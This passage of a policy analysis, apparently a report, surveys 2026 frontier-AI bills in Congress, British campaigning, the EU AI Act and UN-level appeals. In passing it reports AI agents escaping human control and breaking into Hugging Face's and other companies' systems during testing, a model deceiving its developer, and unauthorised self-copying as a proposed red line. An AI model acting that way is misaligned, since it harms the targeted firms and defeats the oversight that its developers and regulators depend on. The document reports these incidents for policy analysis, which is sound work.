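A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would write minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days. The bill would also have verifiers judge whether the largest companies had reduced the risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Illinois's auditors will not have such a standard to apply.

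That standard is loose because it doesn't specify how the verifier should weigh benefits against risks. A model might, for example, speed up cancer research but carry a one in 1,000 chance of helping someone start a pandemic. The company would also choose and pay the verifier. The signers of the September letter wanted officials to make such judgements, so the bill only partly meets their first demand.

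The bill would let the government stop a model in an emergency. Suppose a verifier concludes that Kestrel, the imaginary model from the certification example, presents an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring 50 people. The verifier has 72 hours to refer the case to the commerce secretary, who can suspend Kestrel's development, release or internal use. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close for that. This provisional order expires after 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only with a fresh finding. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to the federal courts in Washington. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

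The government would have to show that Kestrel is dangerous, as under Anthropic's draft bill, so a model that nobody could assess would stay on the market. The procedure would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. That would make it harder for the administration to improvise, as it did with export controls that summer, although officials could still cite another reason for holding a model back.

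The July bill addressed some of the complaints about the June draft. It makes a model's deception of its developer a reportable incident if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It also preempts fewer state rules, only those on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Nat Purser of AVERI, the auditing non-profit, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, and said it followed "substantial engagement and feedback". Scott Peters, a California Democrat who had backed the June draft, gave similar credit to researchers and civil society advocates in a release from the Office of Rep. Obernolte. However, the bill left out the draft's whistleblower protections.

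The narrower preemption still covered the laws campaigners most wanted to keep. The summary from Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets of the preemption. The preemption would probably also have prevented California from adopting its November 2026 proposal that independent bodies test models during training.

### Where the Senate talks got stuck

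*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that people close to the talks thought only one bill had a chance of passing before 2027. Thune was writing it with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Thune decided which bills reached the Senate floor, and Cruz chaired the committee that would examine this one. The bill would need Democratic support to reach 60 votes.

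The senators had not published the bill's text, but Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed the terms that Reuters had learned from Senate aides and others. The bill would have created a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could have challenged that decision in federal court. The bill would also have overridden state AI laws.

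The power to block releases went beyond the demands in the September letter. But the senators offered less on standards, since a duty of care sets no specific rules in advance. Overriding state laws was the opposite of the letter's third demand.

The negotiators disagreed mainly over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers must work with government experts to verify and test their models. Government testers have no client to please, and they can use classified knowledge of biological and nuclear weapons that a private firm would struggle to get. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for private testers because the science is immature. Nobody yet knows how much testing is enough, and the best independent work comes from a few small organisations that depend on whatever access they can negotiate. Licensing private verifiers, it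 argues, would bring money and talent into the field faster than a single government office could. That may well be true, but more money would not stop evaluators from wanting to keep their clients happy.

The negotiators had also not settled how much power the government would have over releases. If it needed a court's permission to stop a model, for example, a developer might release it before a judge heard the case. Letting the government act first and the company sue afterwards would be faster, but an official could then delay a harmless model for weeks.

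Cruz and the signers of the September letter may also have had different dangers in mind. Cruz wrote on X that the bill would address catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", while the signers were alarmed by AI agents that had escaped human control and broken into computer systems. A law limited to Cruz's two categories might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

A day after the first article, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that senators disagreed over how far the bill should go. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, had publicly voiced her concerns. She was not one of the three negotiators, but she had helped defeat Cruz's moratorium in 2025, and Democrats on the committee would probably listen to her.

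It is unclear what prompted the senators to act. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, attributes the bill largely to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving models might lead to human extinction. Coxon's warning probably made the talks more urgent, but it can't fully explain them, because Cruz had already scheduled a markup, a session at which a committee amends and votes on a bill, before the August recess. He cancelled it to concentrate on child safety.

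Gold's sources thought the bill might appear within a week. Almost three months later, on 4 December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills before Congress in *The strongest AI bills yet*, and the senators' draft was not among them. In the meantime, Politico had published Anthropic's draft bill, which Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

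### A bill to ban superintelligence, and a warning to candidates

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It is the closest proposal in Congress to the prohibition that more than 130,000 people had called for by signing the Statement on Superintelligence.

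The statement left the test for superintelligence open, but the bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that this would criminalize companies that build today's AI. The list of traits is difficult to draft because a short one might miss a dangerous system, while a long one covers products that people already use. Reason also reported in that article that Casar's priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI.

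Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, took a position between a ban and the FRONTIER Act. According to Gold, his five-step plan included certification of new models, criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had already proposed a measure similar to certification. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* called for a compulsory federal testing programme, partly to collect the evidence that Congress would need for later rules.

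The elections on 3 November, for every House seat and about a third of Senate seats, gave campaigners another way to get lawmakers' attention that autumn. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reported on 7 October that a letter led by Guardrails Action warned politicians to expect "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations.

Conservatives and progressives both signed the September letter, which appealed to senators' judgement, but the October letter was a threat from progressive groups alone. Such a threat can sway politicians who find the arguments unconvincing, but only if they believe the groups can influence votes. It was unlikely to worry Republicans in safe seats, who had little to fear from progressive voters.

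### Three bills after the election

On 19 November, sixteen days after the election, Representative Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act. They published a discussion draft on 2 December. Around the same time, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act.

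All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced AI and would give the government power to block dangerous models. None would displace stronger state laws, so all three fully meet the September letter's third demand.

The SAFE AI Act is the closest match overall. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers, and Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". The December text is more specific. Hashim and colleagues explain that models would have to meet government safety standards, and that government evaluators based inside the companies would test each model before the developer released it or used it internally. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably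 dangerous.

Those evaluators meet the demand for independence differently from the private auditors in other bills, because the developer could not choose them, pay them or threaten to replace them. But the government would need to recruit enough qualified people to place in every leading company, and it pays less than those companies do.

The bill would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people or companies. If another developer's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, for example, the company could rely on this rule without waiting for an attorney general to act.

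The SAFE AI Act goes much further than the letter on one subject. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing office, require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to forbid fully automated AI research. They see the bill's slow start as its main weakness. The secretary's emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, six months after Illinois's audits.

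The MONITOR Act is the only one of the three bills that would create a full licensing system, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The burden of proof would move to the developer, as with aircraft and drugs. Private verifiers would do the testing. This fits a September newsletter, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, in which Schiff (2026) praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted the law to require them everywhere. Of the three bills, the MONITOR Act comes closest to what Humans First asked Trump for in May.

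Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act requires the least. It relies on private verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards, so it meets the second and third demands but not the first.

A smaller bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, deals only with self-improvement. It would direct the Commerce Department's testing office to track how well AI systems can develop their successors. Rep. Whitesides's office presents the bill as an answer to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July letter from more than 1,300 people who work for the main AI developers. Sponsors rarely name a letter as the reason for a bill. But this bill would mainly give the government information about self-improvement, not limit it.

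The table below compares the main proposals with the letter's three demands. A dash marks a point that is unclear from public accounts of the proposal.

| Proposal | Standards set by government | Compulsory independent audits | State laws | Enforcement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June | No, companies write their own frameworks | Some auditing rules | Bars laws on model development for three years | Up to $1 million a day | Draft, followed by the FRONTIER Act |
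| FRONTIER Act, July | In part, minimum contents for frameworks | Yes, yearly audits, plus private verifiers for the largest developers | Displaces state frontier laws | Up to $1 million a day, temporary orders to stop a model | Introduced in the House, not passed |
| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar draft, September | A duty of care | Disputed | Overrides state AI laws | Power to block releases, subject to court challenge | No text when Reuters reported the terms |
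| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September | A ban and a pause | – | – | New federal department | Introduced, not passed |
| FRONTIER Act, revised in November | No | Yes, by private verifiers | Leaves stronger laws in place | Power to block dangerous models | Revised by Trahan, not passed |
| SAFE AI Act, November and December | Yes | Yes, by government evaluators | Leaves stronger laws in place | Power to block releases, civil penalties, liability | Discussion draft |
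| MONITOR Act, December | Yes, through a licence | Yes, by private verifiers | Leaves stronger laws in place | No release without approval | Introduced in the Senate, not passed |

The most consistent change is that the proposals restrict state AI laws less and less. In 2025, House Republicans wanted to block most of these laws for ten years. The June 2026 draft included a three-year ban on state laws about model development, the July bill would displace only state laws that overlapped with it, and the three latest bills would leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

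The move away from preemption may partly reflect a change in who was writing the bills. Obernolte, who sponsored the July version of the FRONTIER Act, is not formally on the revised one, although Trahan has said the two are still talking. As late as September, the Senate draft, which had two Republicans among its three authors, would have overridden state laws. Of the three bills that respect state laws, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. Democrats may have dropped preemption because they no longer needed to offer it, while many Republicans still wanted it.

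Maloy's support therefore matters more than one member's support usually would. Her own state, Utah, has regulated AI, and she welcomed the bill because it "leaves room for Utah and other states". The same attachment to state powers led Republicans to oppose the moratorium in 2025, which helped defeat it, and has now helped one of them support a federal safety law.

### A new Congress with an old dispute over committees

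The two-year Congress that began in January 2025 ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill it has not passed by then expires. This matters little for the SAFE AI Act, which existed only as a draft, but unless H.R. 9925 passes first, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and start the legislative process again.

Democrats are due to take control of Congress in January, Hashim and colleagues report. The majority party chooses committee chairs and decides which bills get a vote, so sponsors of the November bills should find it easier to get hearings. Passing a law will still take Republican support, both to reach 60 votes in the Senate and to override any veto by Trump. The September White House accord left open the possibility of putting its audit commitments into law, but Trump has given little sign that he would accept a licence.

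House Democrats also have to decide which committee should lead. LaCasse cites a Politico report that Bill Foster of Illinois and Ted Lieu of California want a select committee on AI with the power to issue subpoenas. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, was reportedly open to the idea. But Democrats on committees that already oversee parts of AI may not want to share that oversight.

House committees' responsibilities for AI overlap considerably. Trahan sits on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles much of the regulation of business, while the Science Committee oversees the institute that houses the government's AI testers. The Senate has a similar problem. Cruz's Commerce Committee was preparing legislation in September when Hawley told OpenAI that a subcommittee of the Homeland Security Committee would investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

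A select committee could question companies about such incidents without first settling who regulates them. But select committees usually cannot send bills to the floor, so a safety law would probably still have to pass through the committees whose members are reluctant to give up jurisdiction over the subject.

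## How have such appeals fared in Britain, the European Union and the United Nations?

A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass the bills it wants. It faces no equivalent of the US Senate's 60-vote threshold, and the order in which committees consider a bill rarely matters. Labour won such a majority in July 2024 after promising binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. By December 2026 it had not introduced a bill, and British campaigners had spent two years trying to hold it to that promise.

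### One briefing, one signature

ControlAI runs the main campaign. Its staff approach members of parliament individually, explain why superintelligence might lead to human extinction, and ask each to publicly support a short statement. By its own count, ControlAI has briefed over 150 parliamentarians since November 2024, as well as the prime minister's office. It also gives the public a tool for writing to their MPs.

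Members sign ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which has three short paragraphs. The first notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. The second contrasts specialised AI, which helps science and public services, with superintelligent systems, which "would compromise national and global security". The third urges Britain to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

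That last sentence is well judged, because a Labour MP can sign it without opposing Labour policy, and a Conservative can sign it and accuse Labour of breaking its promise. ControlAI campaigns to prohibit the development of superintelligence, but a member who signs has agreed only to regulation of some kind.

More than 100 parliamentarians had signed by December 2025, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an outside evaluation, cites ControlAI's count of 125 as of 5 May 2026. Fortune reported more than 125 in late July, so growth seems to have slowed.

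ControlAI's list had about 120 names in May, but that total overstates support at Westminster. It included 44 MPs, about 7 per cent of the Commons, and 44 members of the House of Lords. The other 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures, which have no vote on a bill at Westminster. The list's political range is more impressive. It includes John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour movement, and Desmond Swayne, from the right of the Conservative Party, as well as a former AI minister, Viscount Camrose, and a former defence secretary, Lord Browne.

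Ministers can probably learn more from a signature that follows a briefing than from one on a mass letter, because the member has at least heard the argument and had a chance to object. The MIT interviews with signatories of the 2023 pause letter showed that people sometimes sign texts they disagree with or haven't finished reading. But members who agree to a meeting about extinction are likely to be more sympathetic than those who ignore the email, so the campaign's success with the first 150 is weak evidence of how the rest would respond.

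The results listed in the evaluation include two debates in the Lords and one amendment in the Commons. ControlAI advised on a 2026 amendment that would let the government order British data centres to shut down in an AI emergency, and more than ten MPs supported it. Because the power would cover only data centres in Britain, it would be of limited use against a model running elsewhere, such as in Texas.

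With help from parliamentary lawyers, ControlAI has also written a full bill and presented it to the prime minister's office. It is looking for an MP who is not a minister to introduce the text as a private member's bill. Ministers control most of the Commons timetable and such bills seldom become law unless the government gives them time, so in practice the campaign still has to persuade the government.

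### The bill and the G20

In December 2025, the British government responded to the campaign by saying that existing rules were sufficient, Digital Watch reported. That position became harder to defend during 2026. In September, a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, gave a different answer on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He warned that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" and could soon improve itself "without human direction" (Self, 2026, *Burnham*). He wanted countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems.

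The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out a plan to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will pursue it through its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. Business Quarter reported that he wanted international principles to come before a British bill.

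There is a reasonable case for that order. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company and most of its rivals are American. A developer that disliked a British law could release its models in Britain later than elsewhere. Common principles would reduce that risk.

But G20 declarations are not binding, and Britain would still need a law to turn the compact into duties for companies. Any one of the larger members could also stall the talks. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, sees an opportunity for Britain to lead but thinks it needs the support of the United States and China. Two months before Burnham spoke, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).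 If the bill depends on Trump's agreement, it may be delayed for a long time.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has relied on developers' cooperation for access. Britain could pass a short bill to make that access compulsory while its diplomats negotiate international rules. The institute's findings support acting soon. It considers that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

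Burnham's warning sounds much like ControlAI's briefings, and the group had briefed his office, or at least his predecessor's. He also had more immediate reasons for concern. The institute had given its assessment, and he told MPs there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before. ControlAI can fairly claim to have made the subject familiar in Westminster, but its campaign has not yet led to a bill.

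### The law Europe already has

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. Since 2 August 2025, the Act has required companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Some exemptions apply to open-source models.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The developer must:

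- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at the level of the whole Union;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission;
- protect the model and its hardware against attack.

These rules are binding. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $100 billion in revenue, that means up to $3 billion, compared with California's $1 million per violation. The Commission's power to fine developers began in August 2026, a year after the duties took effect, and models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

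In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that explains how developers can meet the duties. In many cases it also calls for independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models. The code is voluntary, but a company that rejects it has to show compliance some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

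The EU's AI Act requires testing and incident reporting and lets regulators remove a model after release, but it does not require approval beforehand. It goes further than disclosure but stops short of prohibition. It applies mainly to models that a company puts on the European market, so most of it probably does not cover an unreleased model that an American company uses internally.

### Letters for and against delay

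The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no rules specific to general-purpose models. While the European Parliament and national governments were adding such rules in 2023, supporters and opponents wrote letters. In April more than 50 experts and institutions, organised by the AI Now Institute, argued that the Act must cover these models. Timnit Gebru, who had criticised the pause letter two weeks earlier, was among them. In June more than 150 executives, from companies such as Siemens, Renault and Airbus, warned that the Parliament's version would damage European competitiveness.

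In autumn 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing the draft EU AI Act's binding duties on the largest models with codes of conduct. Scientists including Yoshua Bengio signed letters opposing this. The compromise reached that December kept the binding duties but applied the heaviest only to the most powerful models, so neither side got everything it asked for.

Once the law was in force, companies and civil society groups argued over its timetable. On 3 July 2025, a month before the duties on general-purpose models began, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years. The pause would have covered both general-purpose models and "high-risk" systems, meaning AI used for decisions such as whom to hire or lend to. A Commission spokesman rejected the request, saying, "There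 is no grace period. There is no pause." Around fifty civil society organisations and academics then wrote to oppose any delay, within days of the companies' request.

The duties on general-purpose models took effect on time. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law that would, among other things, postpone the rules for high-risk systems. Shortly before, 127 civil society groups and trade unions had written to oppose the package, calling it a rollback of digital rights.

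The appeals did not stop the delay. By the summer of 2026 the EU had finalised the Omnibus and deferred the high-risk duties by 16 months (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). These duties will now begin in December 2027 instead of August 2026. The Act's transparency rules, such as the requirement to tell people when they are dealing with AI, took effect in August 2026.

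The companies got two-thirds of the delay they wanted on one part of the law and none on the other. The Commission had several other reasons to delay the rules on high-risk systems. European standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had told the EU in 2024 that its regulation was holding back its economy, and the American government was complaining about European technology rules. Any of these could have caused a delay without a letter. The late standards also best explain why the two parts of the law fared differently, since the code of practice for general-purpose models was ready, if only just.

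The defeat of the American moratorium on state AI laws suggested that it is easier to defend existing rules than to win new ones. Europe is a partial exception. The rules there were already law, so companies seeking a delay needed the Commission, the Parliament and national governments to agree on an amendment. The companies still won a delay to the rules on high-risk systems, with support from governments worried about growth.

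The duties to test the most powerful models and report incidents stayed in force, and for safety campaigners that is more important than the delay. The civil society groups were still right to treat the delay as a loss, because the postponed rules protect people from unfair or careless decisions by AI systems.

### A treaty by the end of 2026

Campaigners who want binding global rules need states to sign a treaty. On 22 September 2025 the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a high-level UN meeting in New York. Its signers urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI developer or user may cross, with "robust enforcement mechanisms".

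The Global Call for AI Red Lines launched in 2025 with the support of more than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations (*Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025). The individuals included ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society and a research centre at Berkeley organised the call. By July 2026, it had the support of more than 300 people and 90 organisations.

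Unlike most of the American letters, this call has Chinese support. Its signers include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the AI developer Z.ai and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, signed as individuals. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk did not sign. Jackson (2025) noted in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It’s Too Late* that all three had signed earlier appeals, and that the crucial difference was the demand for binding regulation.

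The Global Call for AI Red Lines does not endorse any particular red line, but its website gives examples. Some are forbidden uses, such as giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons, and others are forbidden behaviours, such as a system copying itself without human authorisation. The campaign expects that, under a treaty, states would agree on the prohibitions, national regulators would license advanced systems and punish violations, and an international body would verify compliance, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites.

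The deadline was hardly realistic, and the organisers' own plan did not meet it. They suggested that states could endorse initial red lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and refine them at a UN meeting in July. A General Assembly resolution would then invite negotiations by the end of the year, or a group of willing states would launch them. Even if every step had succeeded, states would only have started treaty talks by the end of 2026, not reached an agreement with enforcement. In *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter*, Semafor doubted at the outset that the United States and China would slow down to enact red lines.

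### What governments have agreed

All 193 UN member states met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Tanner and colleagues report that, of the groups that sent written submissions beforehand, only governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most others ranked safety first. This is a serious obstacle for a campaign that depends on governments to succeed. Many poorer countries worry more about lacking access to AI than about AI escaping control.

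The campaigners had also hoped that the UN's new scientific panel on AI would publish a brief on workable red lines. Two of their signers, Bengio and Ressa, co-chair the panel, but they declined to make policy recommendations in its first report because they thought doing so would politicise its evidence. The panel's planned briefs are on other subjects. The Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, in May 2027.

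Other governments were organising separately. At a Washington summit in June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed.

By September the summer's incidents had made safety more urgent. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wrote to states and AI developers on 14 September to warn of "unprecedented risks", according to CNA's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026). A week later, national leaders published an open letter. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists representatives of 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore, as well as European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. The next day, Stanciuc's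 *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) put the number of countries at 21.

These leaders asked for mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems crossed certain thresholds. They addressed the demand for mandatory testing to companies, which is odd because companies cannot impose rules on their competitors. Most of the signers lead governments that could propose such a law at home.

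The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the Finnish list, though other leaders could still join. On 22 September, the day after the call appeared, Trump rejected global control of AI at the General Assembly, while Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a multilateral framework, with independent oversight, for managing AI risks. At a Security Council meeting the next day, Altman called for common standards for measuring what frontier models can do. Amodei suggested narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)).

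Amodei's example resembles a red line, and it is probably the easiest one to accept because the Biological Weapons Convention already bans states from developing biological weapons by any means. Limits on how AI companies build their models would be much harder to agree on. CeSIA and The Future Society asked for such a limit on 24 September in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which urges governments to restrict recursive self-improvement.

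By early December there was no agreement on red lines. Guterres had meanwhile set a new target, calling on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). That puts the deadline in late 2027.

### The Paris Call

A meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron on 9 November produced the most detailed text that governments and companies have signed together since the Global Call. Lists of the signatories published the next day differ. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Both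 name OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia, and Stanciuc adds the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build in ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. They also agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them wide discretion to refuse it. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and everyone agreed to share information about serious incidents.

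CeSIA judged the declaration unenforceable. It names no penalty and no authority that could impose one, and it sets no shared limit on risk beyond which a developer would have to stop. The signatories do commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight, and this commitment could gain force later. Much of it is already law in the EU. Britain has no frontier AI statute, so the commitment will mean little there until Parliament passes one.

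Companies may find such declarations easier to accept than laws. Mistral signed the Paris Call 16 months after its chief executive asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act, which requires the company to take some of the same steps.

The Paris Call gives some evidence of which letters diplomats noticed. Its preamble credits several earlier efforts with laying the groundwork, including the Security Council meeting and the leaders' *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. It does not mention the Global Call for AI Red Lines, though CeSIA had worked on that for more than a year and held workshops with diplomats from over twenty countries. The workshops may still have influenced the declaration, since it covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, three of the six dangers that the organisers say came up every time. But officials could also have taken those subjects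 from the news.

### What a letter could change in each place

In Brussels, letters are about the dates and details of an existing law, the AI Act, and how strictly the Commission enforces it. These are modest requests, and the Commission can act on many of them. Only the Commission can formally propose amendments to the Act, so a letter to its president reaches the person who decides whether to reopen the law. This access helps companies as much as campaigners. Scientists might now do more good by writing to the AI Office about a particular model's failures than by defending the Act in general, because the office can open an inquiry without a vote.

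In Britain, a letter could help persuade the government to find time for a bill. More signatures from the opposition or the Lords would add little, since their support is already visible. A few dozen more Labour MPs would be harder for Burnham to ignore, particularly if they said they would vote for an amendment he opposed. The clearest sign of success would be a frontier AI bill in the next King's Speech, which lists the laws the government plans to pass.

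A UN treaty cannot bind a state that refuses to sign it, even if every scientist supports it. An open letter can put a subject on the UN's agenda and give smaller countries a text to work from. It might also encourage willing states to go ahead without the great powers, as they did when they banned landmines. But a treaty on frontier AI that left out the United States and China would miss nearly all the leading developers, unless its members required developers to comply in order to sell to their citizens.

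The EU already requires any American company that wants European customers to test its most powerful models and report serious incidents, even if the company has never agreed to any treaty. For now, campaigners who want to bind American developers from abroad have more to gain from strict enforcement of the EU's rules, and from a British law with similar reach, than from another UN declaration.

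## How do AI companies, their staff and their political funds respond?

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to prepare for a time when the industry might need to slow down. Anthropic endorsed the letter, but three months later it was objecting to one of the enforcement powers in the Senate's draft AI bill. These positions are compatible, since a company can want the option of a slowdown and still dislike a particular law.

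### What the staff asked for

A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into other companies' systems during testing. The signers wrote about a broader concern, that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research and that AI might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

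The letter's request doesn't require anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said that "they don't want a pause", only the ability to have one later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter doesn't name an agency, a deadline or any duty for developers. The tools for a later pause would presumably include ways to check how much computing power a company uses for automated research, because nobody could enforce a limit without them.

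akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories from the letter's website that day. Of the 1,134 people on it, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Nearly a quarter were anonymous. The total later reached 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, noted that SpaceX's xAI was conspicuously missing. He also passed on a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Senior researchers were much more likely to sign than these averages suggest.

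One signer was Dean Ball, who had objected in 2025 that the Statement on Superintelligence didn't explain how a ban would work. He had since joined OpenAI. He wrote that he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan for carrying one out.

OpenAI said the world might at some point need to pace AI development, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's involvement makes the letter weaker evidence of what staff independently think, but better evidence of what the companies would accept.

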